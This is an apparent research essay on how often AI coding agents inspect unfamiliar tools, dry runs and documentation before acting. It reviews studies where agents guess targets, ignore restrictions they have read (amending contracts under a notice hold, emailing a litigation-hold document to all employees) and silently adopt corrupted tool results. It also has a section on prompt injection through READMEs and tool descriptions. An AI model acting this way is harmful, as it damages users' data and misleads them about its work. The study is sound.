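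HashiCorp's *Command: refresh* explains that `terraform refresh` leaves the real infrastructure alone but updates Terraform's record to match it. HashiCorp has deprecated the command because its default behaviour is unsafe when credentials are misconfigured.

Kubernetes runs software across a cluster of machines, and `kubectl` is its command-line client. According to the description of its two dry-run modes, which the build tool Cake reproduces, the client mode only prints the object that `kubectl` would send, while the server mode submits the request without storing the result. In GitHub's *kubectl apply --dry-run=client attempts to connect to the server*, a user reported running the client mode on a machine that deliberately had no cluster credentials. The command asked for connection details and failed, and a reply confirmed that the client mode is known to need access to the cluster.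 An agent that had read only the description could reasonably conclude that the client mode works offline.

The server mode has a stronger guarantee: a Kubernetes dry-run request won't store anything or have any other side effects. The request goes through every normal stage except storage, including any webhooks, which are calls to other services that check or alter the request. If the real request would trigger a component with side effects, the server rejects the dry run. A webhook's developer declares whether it has side effects, so the guarantee depends on that declaration being accurate.

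Kubernetes requires the same permissions for a dry run as for the real request, so an administrator can't use them to let an agent preview a change but not make it. An agent that contacts the Kubernetes API directly must write `dryRun=All` because, according to the documentation, `dryRun` without a value allows side effects.

Ansible configures machines by running lists of tasks called playbooks. In check mode, the modules that carry out these tasks report what they would have changed, if they support the mode. Ansible's *Validating tasks* notes that other modules do nothing and report nothing. A task missing from the preview may therefore still make changes in the real run. More dangerously, a task marked `check_mode: false` makes real changes even during a check. An agent can search the playbook and any files it includes for this setting before running the check. Playbooks written for Ansible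 versions before 2.2 may use `always_run: true` instead.

**PowerShell**, Microsoft's command shell, offers `-WhatIf` on many commands to preview changes. Programmers support it by placing each change inside a check called `ShouldProcess`. When a user adds `-WhatIf`, the check prints a description of the change and skips it. Marquette, in *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, recommends placing the check tightly around the change, so that the setup and validation code still runs and the preview shows any errors. But because code outside the check still runs, if a programmer forgets to put a direct file deletion inside it, running the command with `-WhatIf` will delete the file.

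The setting can also get lost when a function in one script module calls a function in another, since the second function doesn't inherit `-WhatIf`. Two modules may each preview correctly on their own and still make real changes when one calls the other. Marquette considers this very dangerous and advises testing the combination or assuming that it doesn't work. For an agent considering a destructive command, reading the code is better than testing, because the agent can check whether the first function passes `-WhatIf` on explicitly.

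**pip** installs Python packages. ManKier's *pip3.15-install*, a copy of its manual page, describes `--dry-run` as printing what pip would install without installing it. To work that out, pip needs each package's metadata, such as its version and dependencies. Some packages come only as source code, not as ready-to-install wheels. For these, according to pip's *Build System Interface*, pip installs the package's build tools in a temporary folder and calls them to generate the metadata, so a dry run can run code that the package's author chose. The build environment, which the documentation calls "isolated", keeps different versions of packages apart but doesn't stop the code from reading the user's files.

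Knechtel demonstrated in *Python packaging* (2025) that `pip download` can also run a package's code, although people may use it to inspect a package before running anything. Adding `--only-binary=:all:` makes pip accept only prebuilt packages, called wheels, and fail if there are none. To inspect source code, the agent can download the archive directly from the Python Package Index, the public collection pip gets packages from, and unpack it.

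### Has this happened to an agent?

There appears to be no documented case in which an AI agent's help request or dry run caused a real change. The closest example, retold by Knechtel, involves a person, the security researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who wanted to know which Python packages depended on certain compiled code. Dolan-Gavitt set out to run `pip install --dry-run` on all 397,267 packages in the index, without realising that this could run their setup code. Many packages were available as wheels, so far fewer than 397,267 ran any code. Even so, the process left two cartoon pictures in Dolan-Gavitt's home folder, and a package that was never identified tried to run `sudo`, the command for gaining administrator rights. The clean-up took a long time.

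The lack of reports about agents is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because someone reviewing a session after something has gone wrong has little reason to suspect a command that ends in `--help` or `--dry-run`.

### How to look safely

With an unfamiliar tool, an agent can avoid most of these problems by checking, before each look, whether it would start a program:

1. Find the tool's file and check whether it is text. On Linux, `command -v` gives the location of an installed command and `file` gives the type, and neither runs the tool. If it is text, open it.
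2. Before running `--help`, find the line that parses the arguments. Check that nothing above it writes, deletes or sends anything, including code in imported files.
3. If the file isn't readable, use the manual page or the publisher's documentation. Run `--help` if the documentation lists it and the program comes from a trusted source.
4. Before a dry run, confirm in the code or manual that it holds back the particular effects that would cause harm.
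5. If the answer is still unclear, run the tool in a sandbox without real credentials or network access, or ask the user.

With `reset_demo`, the agent would finish this procedure at the first step, because the script is four lines long and the first command deletes a database. The agent was less careful in the earlier session with `sweep`, where it ran `--help` and then `--preview` without opening the script. Both options worked as expected, but the agent had no evidence beforehand that they would. Opening the file would have shown whether the script handled `--help` and whether `--preview` skipped the deletion.

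### Hostile instructions in documentation

Opening a file as text runs no code, but it puts the file's contents into the agent's context. Those contents may include passwords, which can then end up in session logs. They may also include instructions from someone who wants to misuse the agent. A language model receives the user's request, tool descriptions and file contents together as text, and it may follow a sentence in a README as if the user had written it. This is called prompt injection, and Red Hat lists it among the security risks of MCP servers.

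Any text associated with a tool can carry such instructions, including source code comments, error messages and the output of a dry run. MCP tool descriptions need particular care because the harness may load them before the agent decides to inspect anything. Skipping inspection therefore doesn't remove the risk, although reading more documents does expose the agent to more authors who could have planted instructions.

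Models can readily follow text from a server, as GPT-5-Mini usually did in the GitHub sessions that tested server instructions. Those instructions were helpful, so the result doesn't show how often agents obey hostile text. The inconsistent descriptions that Shi and colleagues found also don't show how common hostile tools are, since a description that includes a missing function is more likely to be a mistake than an attack.

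The main defence is to treat everything the agent reads about a tool as data. The agent can use the text to learn about the tool, such as which options exist or which step comes first, but it shouldn't take new tasks from the text or treat it as permission to do something the user hasn't allowed. For example, the advice to back up the database before running `archive_users.py` serves the user's request, so the agent can propose a backup, or make one if it has permission. But if a description contains an instruction to open unrelated private files or hide a step from the user, the agent should refuse and report the text to the user.

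This defence depends on the model's judgement, which can fail. Sandboxes and narrow credentials limit the damage when it does. For example, an agent that can't reach the customer database can't delete it, even if a README contains instructions to do so.

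## How often do agents look first when nobody tells them to?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often agents inspect unfamiliar tools before first use in ordinary work. In the closest experiments, inspection rates ranged from 13% to 100%, and fell to 6% or less once agents had used a tool. The agents almost always looked when they couldn't write a call without looking. Logs of real sessions show that agents read a great deal, but not whether they read about a tool before first using it.

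### Counting first looks

The quantity to measure is the first-use inspection rate:

k / n

Here n is the number of first consequential uses of unfamiliar tools, and k is the number of those uses that followed a passive inspection of the same tool. If agents used 50 unfamiliar tools and read about the tool first in 20 of those cases, the rate k/n would be 40%.

A researcher can find first uses by going through each session log in order and noting the first consequential call to each tool. On the command line, this means splitting each shell call into the programs it runs. Claude's shell calls ran 5.6 programs on average in the public logs of SyFI TraceLab, which cover the coding agents Claude and Codex. Programs with many subcommands need to be split further, since using `git status` doesn't count as using `git clean`. The table shows how some sequences would count.

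| What the log shows | In n? | In k? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tools/sweep --help`, then `tools/sweep --keep 3 billing` | Yes | Yes | The agent read about the tool first |
| `tools/sweep --preview billing`, then `tools/sweep billing` | Yes | No | A preview is an exploratory call |
| `tools/sweep --help; tools/sweep billing` in one shell call | Yes | No | The model wrote both commands before it saw the help text |
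| `tools/sweep --help` and nothing more | No | No | The agent never used the tool |
| `rm old.log` | No | No | The tool is familiar |

A log doesn't show which tools the model already knows. Private scripts and brand-new tools are safe to count as unfamiliar. For other tools, a researcher could ask the model to describe the options and defaults from memory, then compare its answer with the current version of the tool.

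If the harness has already put a tool's full definition in the prompt, the agent may have nothing left to look up, and counting this as a skipped inspection would make the agent seem careless. But excluding such tools would hide cases where the definition was too thin and the agent should have read more. Researchers should therefore report separate rates for tools with and without a full definition in the prompt. This requires the complete prompt, which session logs often omit.

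Small samples give very uncertain rates. If agents looked first in 7 of 10 cases, the 95% interval would run from about 40% to 89%. First uses within one session also resemble one another because the model and instructions are the same, so ten from one session provide less evidence than ten from separate sessions.

### Experiments that come close

Xu and colleagues recorded whether agents searched a service's documentation before their first write. The calendar, task list and mail client in their experiment existed nowhere else, so they were unfamiliar to any agent without earlier experience in the experiment. The share of these agents that searched first therefore shows how often agents inspect a tool before first use, although only in a small test environment.

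All of these agents searched when the tool definition left out the field names. When the definition named the fields but didn't explain what a number meant, such as a task's priority, 70% searched. Among agents that had already completed a task with the service, at most 6% searched. More practice reduced searching further, from 4% of runs after one earlier task to none after ten.

Agents also searched more often when they relied on notes from an earlier session (24% to 34% of runs) than when the earlier task was still in the conversation (2%). Xu and colleagues didn't test why, but one possible reason is that a complete earlier call is easier to copy than a note about it.

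A full definition in the prompt seems to reduce searching even on first use. In 144 earlier tasks involving a field or structure that would later change, agents skipped the documentation 135 times. New users always searched when the definition left out the fields, so the definitions in these tasks presumably listed them. A search would then have added little, so the low search rate isn't evidence of carelessness.

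Two features of the experiment probably raised the rates for new users. First, the harness listed a documentation search among the agent's tools and described its purpose, so every prompt contained a reminder that documentation existed. An agent at a command line gets no such reminder about `sweep --help`. Second, when the definition didn't name the fields, the agent could only search or guess, so the 100% figure shows that agents search when they need to but doesn't show that they check habitually.

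*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a related question, whether agents read about a code library before writing a program with it. The agents had the library's source code, examples and documentation in a folder. Given a minimal prompt, agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna read documentation or examples before their first write in 13% of trials, and searched the library's files before their first write in 44%. In 24% of trials they never touched the library's files, and in another 24% they only listed them or printed the version number.

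When the prompt recommended reading the documentation first, the rate rose from 13% to between 87% and 100%. So the agents could find and read it, but mostly didn't unprompted. These figures come from one model. Also, writing a program with a library is less risky than running an unfamiliar command, because the agent can test the program and correct it. Vercel, a web-hosting company, also reported that agents did not open documentation in 56% of its test cases.

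Agents also concluded that libraries lacked features without checking. They made between 88% and 91% of their first claims that a feature was missing before they had written anything. In a sample of 150 trials that Orlanski and colleagues labelled by hand, only 22% to 38% of such claims followed a search for the feature. When such a claim is wrong, it leads the agent to write its own version of something that already exists. With a command-line tool, an agent could wrongly assume that there is no preview option.

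### Documentation in real coding sessions

The most detailed study of ordinary work is by Gao and Chen. They studied 557 sessions from a public collection of agent logs that open-source developers agreed to share, described in *SWE-chat* by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026). Gao and Chen extracted 94,813 events, such as opening a file or running a test, and classified 3,033 (3.2%) as interactions with documentation. These included 1,615 reads and searches, but also 1,401 cases where the agent edited or created a document.

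| Measure | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with any documentation interaction | 316 of 557 | 56.7% | 52.6–60.5% |
| Interactions with API references | 40 of 3,033 | 1.3% | 1.0–1.8% |
| Interactions that the agent started itself | 2,129 of 3,033 | 70.2% | 66.7–73.3% |
| Interactions that followed a failure | 228 of 3,033 | 7.5% | 6.0–9.3% |
| Failures after which the agent first read documentation | 109 of 2,034 | 5.4% | 3.8–7.3% |
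| Failures after which the agent first retried the same action | 404 of 2,034 | 19.9% | 18.2–21.7% |

Gao and Chen calculated most of these intervals by resampling whole sessions. The intervals for API references and retries come from a simpler formula that treats every event as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

Agents seldom opened API references, which describe a programming interface's operations and parameters and are the study's closest category to tool documentation. Most interactions (60.5%) were with instruction files written for agents, such as `CLAUDE.md`, or with the agents' own plans and working notes. An instruction file may explain how to use a project's scripts, so some of these reads could have been tool inspections, but the counts don't separate them.

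The 70.2% figure may overstate how often agents look without being told, because Gao and Chen determined what triggered each interaction from only the four events before it. An instruction from much earlier in the session, or from a file that the harness loaded at the start, would fall outside this window, and they would probably count the resulting read as self-started. The figure also includes writing. Among reads and searches alone, the self-started share was 62.5%.

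After a failure, agents most often read code (31.0%). They retried the same action almost four times as often as they read documentation, and asked the user in only 9 of the 2,034 cases. Reading code is sometimes the better response, since the failing tool may be a script in the project. Retrying can make sense after a network error, but if the agent has misunderstood an option, the same command will probably fail again.

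### Why these figures don't give the first-use rate

None of the shares in the table is a share of first uses of tools. A session in which an agent used 20 unfamiliar tools would count as a session with documentation whether the agent read about one of them or all 20. The study also doesn't link each document to the tool the agent used next, so it can't show whether the agent read about a tool before first using it.

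The method also covers mainly project files, so it misses help output, websites, code comments and preloaded files. An agent that ran `--help` before every unfamiliar command but never opened a project document would score zero, while one that reopened `CLAUDE.md` ten times would score ten, even if the file didn't mention any of the tools the agent used.

The document labels are also uncertain. Rules about file names and locations left 54% of the documentation events in a catch-all category. A language model labelled 500 of the 527 different file paths in that category, and a keyword rule labelled the rest. No person checked the labels. Errors would mainly affect the shares of each document type, such as the 25.1% for working notes, so the finding that agents rarely opened API references is more reliable than the exact percentage.

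Comparisons between agents are also unreliable. Claude Code interacted with documentation in 62.6% of its sessions and Codex in 37.2%, but some agents open files mostly through shell commands, where the file's name appears only in the text of the command. Before Gao and Chen's software could read that text, one family of agents appeared never to have opened a document.

### What public logs could show

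The transcripts that Baumann and colleagues collected include full shell commands, so a researcher could search them for `--help`, `man` and reads of script files. By September 2026, the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions with about two million tool calls. The published breakdown doesn't show how often agents look first, because it groups shell commands by program and has no category for help requests.

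Calls to ToolSearch, which finds tools and loads their definitions, come closer to measuring how often agents look first. Agents made 11,144 of these calls, compared with 27,327 calls to MCP tools that users had installed. But the count mostly reflects the design of the harness rather than a habit of looking first, because about 69% of the data came from Claude Code, which loads many definitions only on demand.

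*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counted 138,488 commands that agents used to observe their environment. Listing folders with `ls` made up 34.1% and reading files with `cat` 31.3%. Another 3.1% were `which`, a command that locates a program without describing it. The ten commands in the published table account for about 98% of the total and don't include `man`, so manual pages made up at most about 2% of these observations. Help requests may not appear in the count, because they start with the name of the tool. Some of the `cat` commands may have opened scripts the agent was about to run.

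TraceLab's public logs can't be used to measure how often agents look first because they leave out arguments. TraceLab shortens `git status && grep x file | head -10` to `git && grep | head`, so `sweep --help` and `sweep billing` would look the same. To protect privacy, it also replaces the names of programs that aren't on a list of common ones.

In SyFI TraceLab's review, 693 of 1,044 program names weren't on that list, but they made up less than 1% of all program runs. The true share of unfamiliar tools may be higher, since `python archive_users.py` counts as a run of Python. Even so, a help-request rate for all commands would mainly reflect how agents use `grep`, `sed` and other programs that models know well, so it could fall to almost zero regardless of how agents approach unfamiliar tools.

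### Related habits: data, code and targets

Agents look first much more consistently when they work with data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, ran GPT-6-Luna about 3,000 times on samples from a well-known survey of fast-food restaurants, asking it to estimate how a higher minimum wage affected employment. They divided each run into ten equal parts and classified every step. In the first part, 94% of agents inspected the data at least once, though the prompt partly encouraged this. The other 6% spent that entire part setting up their software.

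The result is close to the 100% that Xu and colleagues found when the tool definition named no fields. An agent can't write a regression without knowing the column names, just as it can't fill in a form without knowing the fields. But it can guess a command such as `tools/sweep billing` from the script's name, and the guess will run.

Agents also differ in how much they look before acting. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 coding agents on the same 500 programming tasks. How much an agent explored the code before editing depended more on the agent than on the task, and the language model influenced behaviour more than the harness did. If tool inspection works similarly, how often one model inspects tools before first use will be a poor guide to how often another does, and agents won't automatically look more carefully when a task calls for it.

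*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents became more cautious as the stakes rose. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 kinds of task from software operations, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Each task keeps the same environment but has 32 versions of the instruction, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Five combinations of agent and model worked through the resulting 2,208 prompts without asking for approval of each action.

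Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained and in 64.0% when it would have affected shared or production systems. How precisely the user named the target mattered far more. When agents acted, they did exactly what the user intended in 67.9% of runs with a precisely named target, but in only 8.6% with the vaguest description. In the logs, agents picked a plausible target from what they could see and acted on it without asking which one the user meant.

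Ji and colleagues didn't publish how often agents investigated before acting. We can't infer this from the nearly constant action rate, because an agent could have read more before a dangerous operation and then gone ahead. However, the share of safe successes among these runs was also almost the same, at 42.4% for contained operations and 43.0% for dangerous ones, so any extra reading made no visible difference.

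The benchmark also mainly tests whether agents choose the right target, and many of its tools, such as `git` and `make`, are familiar. An agent can know how `git branch -D` works and still delete the wrong branch. The command logs could show whether agents listed the candidates or read configuration files first, but that would measure inspection of the target, not the tool.

### Why agents skip the look

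One proposed explanation for not looking is that agents are confident in what they learned in training. In Orlanski and colleagues' trials with the minimal prompt, every case where the agent ignored the library's files involved a well-known library. Agents skipped the files in 85% of trials with Beautiful Soup, which reads web pages, and 76% of trials with pandas, which handles tables of data. In 92% of the cases where they skipped the files, they still used the library from memory. When they did search a library's files, they were mostly checking names they already had in mind. Between 64% and 87% of their search terms looked like names from code, and only 16% to 20% shared a word with the task.

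Xu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that confidence reduces checking, because they gave some agents experience and withheld it from others on the same tasks. The agents often explained themselves by referring to the earlier task, as in "I already know the format from the previous search." They gave such reasons as often when their experience was outdated as when it was still valid. However, this confidence came from earlier tasks rather than from training.

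Skipping the documentation of a familiar product can be reasonable. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.7% of tasks without documentation, slightly more than with it. But an agent with outdated knowledge seems to behave much like one with current knowledge, so its confidence is a poor guide to when it should check the documentation.

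A familiar-looking name could plausibly lead agents to read the help text less often, but no experiment here isolates its effect. Well-known libraries have familiar names, but models also know a lot about their contents. To separate the two, a researcher could give some agents a private program named `sweep` and others the same program named `prune`, a word that several popular tools use for deleting old data. If agents read the help text less often for `prune`, the name would be the reason.

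Xu and colleagues' results suggest that agents may be less likely to look first when a parameter seems familiar. When a number had an unstated meaning, 30% of new users didn't search, perhaps because the word "priority" and a range from 1 to 4 seemed clear enough. When the documentation didn't explain how a service numbered the months, new users succeeded every time if January was month 1, but in 40% of runs if it was month 0. They seem to have relied on the usual convention.

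Pressure to finish has less support as a general explanation. Orlanski and colleagues gave agents an hour and $2.50 for each problem, regardless of the library. If pressure were the main cause, we would expect agents to have ignored some obscure libraries too. Reasoning effort does matter. GPT-5.6 Luna opened an average of 2.0 library files per trial at a low effort setting and 14.8 at a high one, although the prompt gave detailed instructions to read the library in both cases.

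A count of how often agents look first can also include hurried inspections that miss what the agent needed. In one low-effort trial, an agent checked a search library's source code to see whether the library could reduce words to their stems. It kept only the first 100 lines of output, which cut off the relevant entries, so it concluded that the library lacked the feature and scored zero. All six attempts at medium or high effort used the built-in feature and scored between 79 and 96.

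In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed command-line runs by older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Two people reviewed each run and identified the error that caused it to fail. In 30.7% of runs, the agent had acted on an unverified assumption about the task or environment. In 24.0%, it lacked knowledge of the subject, tool or interface. In only 3.7%, it had acted before doing basic checks.

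In one of these runs, an agent received the message `sudo: not found`, which means the program for gaining administrator rights isn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the requested folder in the wrong place. The folder ended up in the administrator's home directory, so the agent apparently had administrator rights already. Running `id`, which shows the current user, would have revealed this.

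These proportions point to mistaken beliefs more than to haste, but the categories overlap. An agent might leave an assumption unchecked because it is confident or because it is trying to finish quickly, and the log looks the same in both cases. The study also doesn't measure how often agents skip looking, because it classifies errors in failed runs, not every occasion when an agent could have looked. To test the effect of pressure directly, researchers would need to give agents the same unfamiliar tool with different deadlines or budgets and count how often they read about it before using it.

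### How people compare

People often skip the manual too. In "Paradox of the Active User" (1987), John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson described how people learning office software started on their own work straight away, even though spending some time learning first would have saved them effort later. They explained that people want to produce something, so reading feels like a delay (production bias), and that people interpret a new system through what they already know (assimilation bias). Assimilation bias closely resembles what an agent does when it writes a tool call from memory.

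Experience can hold people back in a similar way. Xu and colleagues compare their results with the Einstellung effect, in which people who have solved problems with one method keep using it when a simpler one becomes available. In a study of chess experts, players who knew one solution kept looking at it while reporting that they were searching for a better one. Xu and colleagues say the behaviour is similar but don't claim that the causes are the same.

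Software developers also rely more on code and colleagues than on documentation, according to the research that Gao and Chen review. This finding is hard to compare with the 56.7% of agent sessions that involved documentation, because the studies of developers counted different events. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same unfamiliar tools and record what each opened before the first consequential use.

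The reasons for not looking first may also carry different weight for agents than for people. An agent can read in seconds a help text that takes a person several minutes, so saving time is a weaker reason for the agent to skip it. But a person who learns a tool today can use that knowledge for years, while an agent usually starts its next session without it unless something it read was saved in a memory file or project notes.

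## Does looking first change what the agent does?

Reading about a tool can help an agent use it correctly, with the right options and values, and can also help it avoid harm. Evidence of correct use isn't evidence of safety. For example, an agent might guess a value and run the account-archiving script as `python archive_users.py --days 1y`. The script requires a whole number, so it stops with an error and deletes nothing. After reading the help text, the agent would write `--days 365`, and the script would delete the accounts.

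In experiments, agents use tools correctly much more often when they have documentation. There is less evidence on whether documentation reduces harm, and some of it suggests that documentation increases harm.

### Documentation can raise both success and harm

Early research mostly measured whether agents used tools correctly. According to *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hsieh and colleagues showed in 2023 how much agents depend on comprehensive documentation, and Yuan and colleagues found in 2024 that shorter descriptions with examples led models to invent fewer calls.

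In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) measured success and harm in the same experiment. They built working imitations of Gmail, Slack, and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive. They wrote 20 ordinary tasks and 24 that gave the agent a chance to do harm, for example by sharing a confidential file. They separately varied the documentation and a prompt with ten rules, five of them about safety. The documentation consisted of skills that gave each service's command syntax and linked to longer reference pages.

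Agents running on six models in a harness called OpenClaw completed 0–8% of the ordinary tasks with neither, and 39–63% with both. Agents without documentation made over a thousand calls to subcommands that don't exist. But the share of runs with a harmful action also rose, from 0–4% with neither to 7–23% with both. The agents without help had been safe largely because they achieved so little, and 39–65% of their runs ended within three steps.

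Li and colleagues could separate the effect of the documentation from that of the rules in five combinations of model and harness. In general, documentation raised the rate of harmful actions and the rules counteracted the increase. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Google's own harness acted harmfully in 48% of runs with documentation alone and 33% with both documentation and rules. In OpenClaw, however, the same model acted harmfully slightly more often with both (23%) than with documentation alone (18%).

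These effects may be smaller in ordinary work. Li and colleagues refined the documentation and rules on the same tasks they used for testing, which probably inflated the gain in success. They also designed the safety tasks to lead agents into mistakes.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested one possible explanation for the rise in harm, that any extra text distracts a model from its safety training. Agents were given harmless guides to procedures such as uploading files, then set both ordinary and harmful tasks. On average across five models, the guides raised both accuracy on ordinary tasks and unsafe actions on harmful tasks by 10.3 percentage points. Agents acted unsafely in 53.4% of harmful tasks when the guides matched the task, 43.4% when the guides were chosen at random, and 39.1% when they were given unrelated text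 of the same length, so relevant instructions mattered more than extra length.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the user's request was harmful, but when an agent meets an unfamiliar tool, the request is usually innocent and the danger is in the tool. Documentation that warned of the danger could still prevent harm, but neither experiment tested the effect of such warnings separately. Both used documentation that mainly explains how to do things, like the help text of `archive_users.py`.

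### Checking facts before acting

To avoid harm, an agent has to find the decisive fact before it acts. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with SafeActBench, a benchmark published in October 2026. Its 656 cases come from six fields, including customer service, healthcare and the running of computer systems.

In one example, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. Before issuing it, the agent should confirm that the charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund, and check the amount. An agent that issues the correct refund without making these checks fails.

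The benchmark's software keeps an Evidence Ledger, a record of each fact the agent has established, its source and the person or thing it describes. If R(a) is the set of facts that action a requires, then

Supported(a) ⟺ for every r in R(a), the agent established r before a.

Each fact must be about the right target. If the agent reads that charge C1 was $49.99, it hasn't established the amount of charge C2, even if the two are equal. Fixed rules do the scoring, without a language model. People reviewed 300 of the ledger's judgements and disagreed with five.

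Lin and colleagues ran each of five models in two harnesses, one associated with the model (such as Claude Code for Claude Opus 5) and one that all five shared. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the ten combinations.

| Type of case | Cases | What success requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static judgement | 86 | Decide whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action | 77.9–97.7% |
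| Justified inaction | 175 | Complete the required checks, then take no action | 34.3–72.6% |
| Single action | 131 | Establish the facts, then take one correct action | 31.3–61.1% |
| Chain of actions | 132 | Establish the facts for each step and use earlier results | 12.1–65.2% |
| Branching actions | 132 | The same, with steps that depend on several others | 34.1–65.9% |

Agents judged actions much better than they carried them out. Part of this difference could come from the choice of cases, so Lin and colleagues tested three combinations on the same 100 single-action cases, once for judging and once for acting. Given all the evidence and a proposed action, the agents judged correctly in 95% to 99% of cases. When they had to find the evidence and take the action themselves, they succeeded in 28% to 52%.

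That gap overstates how often agents make the wrong decision, because an agent that acts correctly but skips a check also counts as failing. In another comparison, the agents received the proposed action in both versions, and only their decision counted. The gap was then 5 to 22 points in seven of the eight combinations with enough data. In the eighth, the agents did better when they gathered the evidence themselves.

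When agents acted in single-action cases, they did so before completing the required checks 37.0% to 66.9% of the time. In 21.7% to 62.9% of the cases that called for no action, agents correctly took none but stopped before doing the checks that would justify that decision.

When agents had all the required evidence before acting, they usually succeeded. Nine of the ten combinations succeeded in at least 93.2% of these runs, and the tenth in 83.3%. This suggests that agents struggle mainly with investigating rather than acting. But they may have completed their checks mostly on easier cases, so the figures don't prove that more checking would have made the other runs succeed.

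Lin and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect by adding software that organised the evidence and, in cases with several actions, collected much of it automatically. Overall success rose by only 0.3 to 3.4 points in eight combinations of model and harness, but by 16.2 points for GLM-5.2 in its own harness, ZCode. Without the software, GLM-5.2 in ZCode lacked a required fact at some point in 80.3% of the chain cases. With it, success on those cases rose from 12.1% to 58.0%. Forcing an agent to look first therefore seems to help most when the agent would otherwise do little looking. However, the software also checked the form of the agent's answers, so the evidence may not account for the whole gain.

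### When the evidence is missing

Lin and colleagues also tested whether agents respond to changes in the evidence. In 43 single-action cases, they made one decisive record unavailable. The share of runs in which agents acted fell by 37 to 45 percentage points, so the evidence clearly influenced them, but they still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs in which they still acted, the agent called the tool that should have returned the record, although not necessarily for that record or before acting.

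In 22 of the cases, Lin and colleagues changed a field so that it contradicted a condition for the action. Agents then took the action 55 to 70 percentage points less often.

They also tried several ways of presenting the missing evidence. The table shows how many of 43 runs included an action.

| What the agent received | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task with one decisive record unavailable | 23 | 20 | 23 |
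| A warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| The relevant tool results, already collected | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| The requester's assurance that someone had checked the record | 6 | 10 | 6 |

A general warning made almost no difference. The assurance had the largest effect, making agents more cautious. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a response to the conflict between the requester's claim and the unavailable record. Adding irrelevant records led agents to make about one more information call per run but didn't clearly change how often they acted.

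### Facts about a case and facts about a tool

SafeActBench tests whether an agent checks facts about a case, such as whether a charge is a duplicate. The harness supplies the tools' definitions, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent learns how an unfamiliar tool works. An agent could check every charge and still run `sweep` without reading its help text.

The two tasks have the same structure, however. In both, the agent can look up a decisive fact, but nothing forces it to, and the action may work without it. So the benchmark gives good reason to doubt that an agent that can recognise a dangerous command when shown the code will also check a tool before using it.

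The rates themselves probably don't transfer to tool inspection. The interactive cases required about six separate reads on average, while learning that `sweep` keeps no builds by default takes only one, which should make tool inspection easier. But some SafeActBench tasks mention the checks the agent should make, and the harness offers tools for making them, whereas an agent at a command line usually gets no such prompting.

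The missing-record experiment resembles a common problem with tools. An agent that has read only the help text of `archive_users.py` still lacks the fact it needs to decide whether to run the script. If agents treat missing information in a help text as they treated the unavailable record, many will run the script anyway.

### How a look can fail

Looking first may not change what an agent does. Gao and Chen found that agents in real coding sessions did less testing shortly after reading documentation, but this may be because agents read at stages when there is little to test.

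Sometimes an agent reads a lot but misses the part that matters. In one SafeActBench case, GLM-5.2 had to disable a faulty air-quality sensor and close the maintenance request. It made 19 information calls, confirmed that the sensor wasn't a life-safety device, disabled it in simulation and updated the records. But the ledger had no record of it reading the job's interlock rules, which govern when one device may be off given the state of others. The system therefore rejected the final step, after the sensor was already disabled. With a command-line tool, the equivalent mistake would be to read the general help text but not the help for the subcommand that deletes.

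An agent can also read the right part and then ignore it. In another SafeActBench case, GPT-5.6 Sol retrieved a task record that gave the identifier `cites_filtered_v3`, but submitted `cset_filtered_61` instead. Similarly, the calendar agent in Xu and colleagues' experiment noticed that a field was no longer in the schema and used it anyway.

In a more worrying example from Li and colleagues, a legal review document said that nobody should amend the contracts until the client had received notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, correctly identified the restriction. But the prompt's safety rules, meant to protect the agent from hostile text, told it to reject instructions embedded in documents, so it dismissed the restriction as one of these and changed all five contracts. An agent that refuses new tasks from a document should still follow the document's restrictions on its current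 task.

The wording of what an agent reads can matter too. In a trace from *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro read that a document was under a litigation hold, a restriction connected with a legal dispute. The text stated this as a plain fact, without warning words, and the agent called the document approved and sent it to all employees. On another task, the same model stopped because of a fake warning notice, and on a third it recognised such a notice as unreliable. A few traces can't show how common this is, but the problem would affect source code, because a line such as `DELETE FROM users` states its effect without a warning.

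Noticing a problem often isn't enough to change what an agent does. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave agents corrupted results from a tool that runs code. Two Qwen models mentioned the conflict in their reasoning in 87.9% to 96.0% of the runs in which they adopted the corrupted result. Across all the models and both types of tool, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the runs in which they adopted bad results. The errors were in the tools' output rather than their documentation, but an agent that notices a problem in documentation has the same choice between acting on it and finishing the easiest way.

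More reasoning before acting may help. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In some runs, the user had already stated the risk, such as that someone was pregnant. Agents on three models still took the harmful action in 55% to 81% of these runs with extended reasoning switched off, and in 6% to 29% with it set high. Software can also check each action separately, without relying on the agent to heed what it read. Zhang and colleagues found that such a guard cut unsafe actions by 24 to 46 points and kept some of the gain on ordinary tasks.

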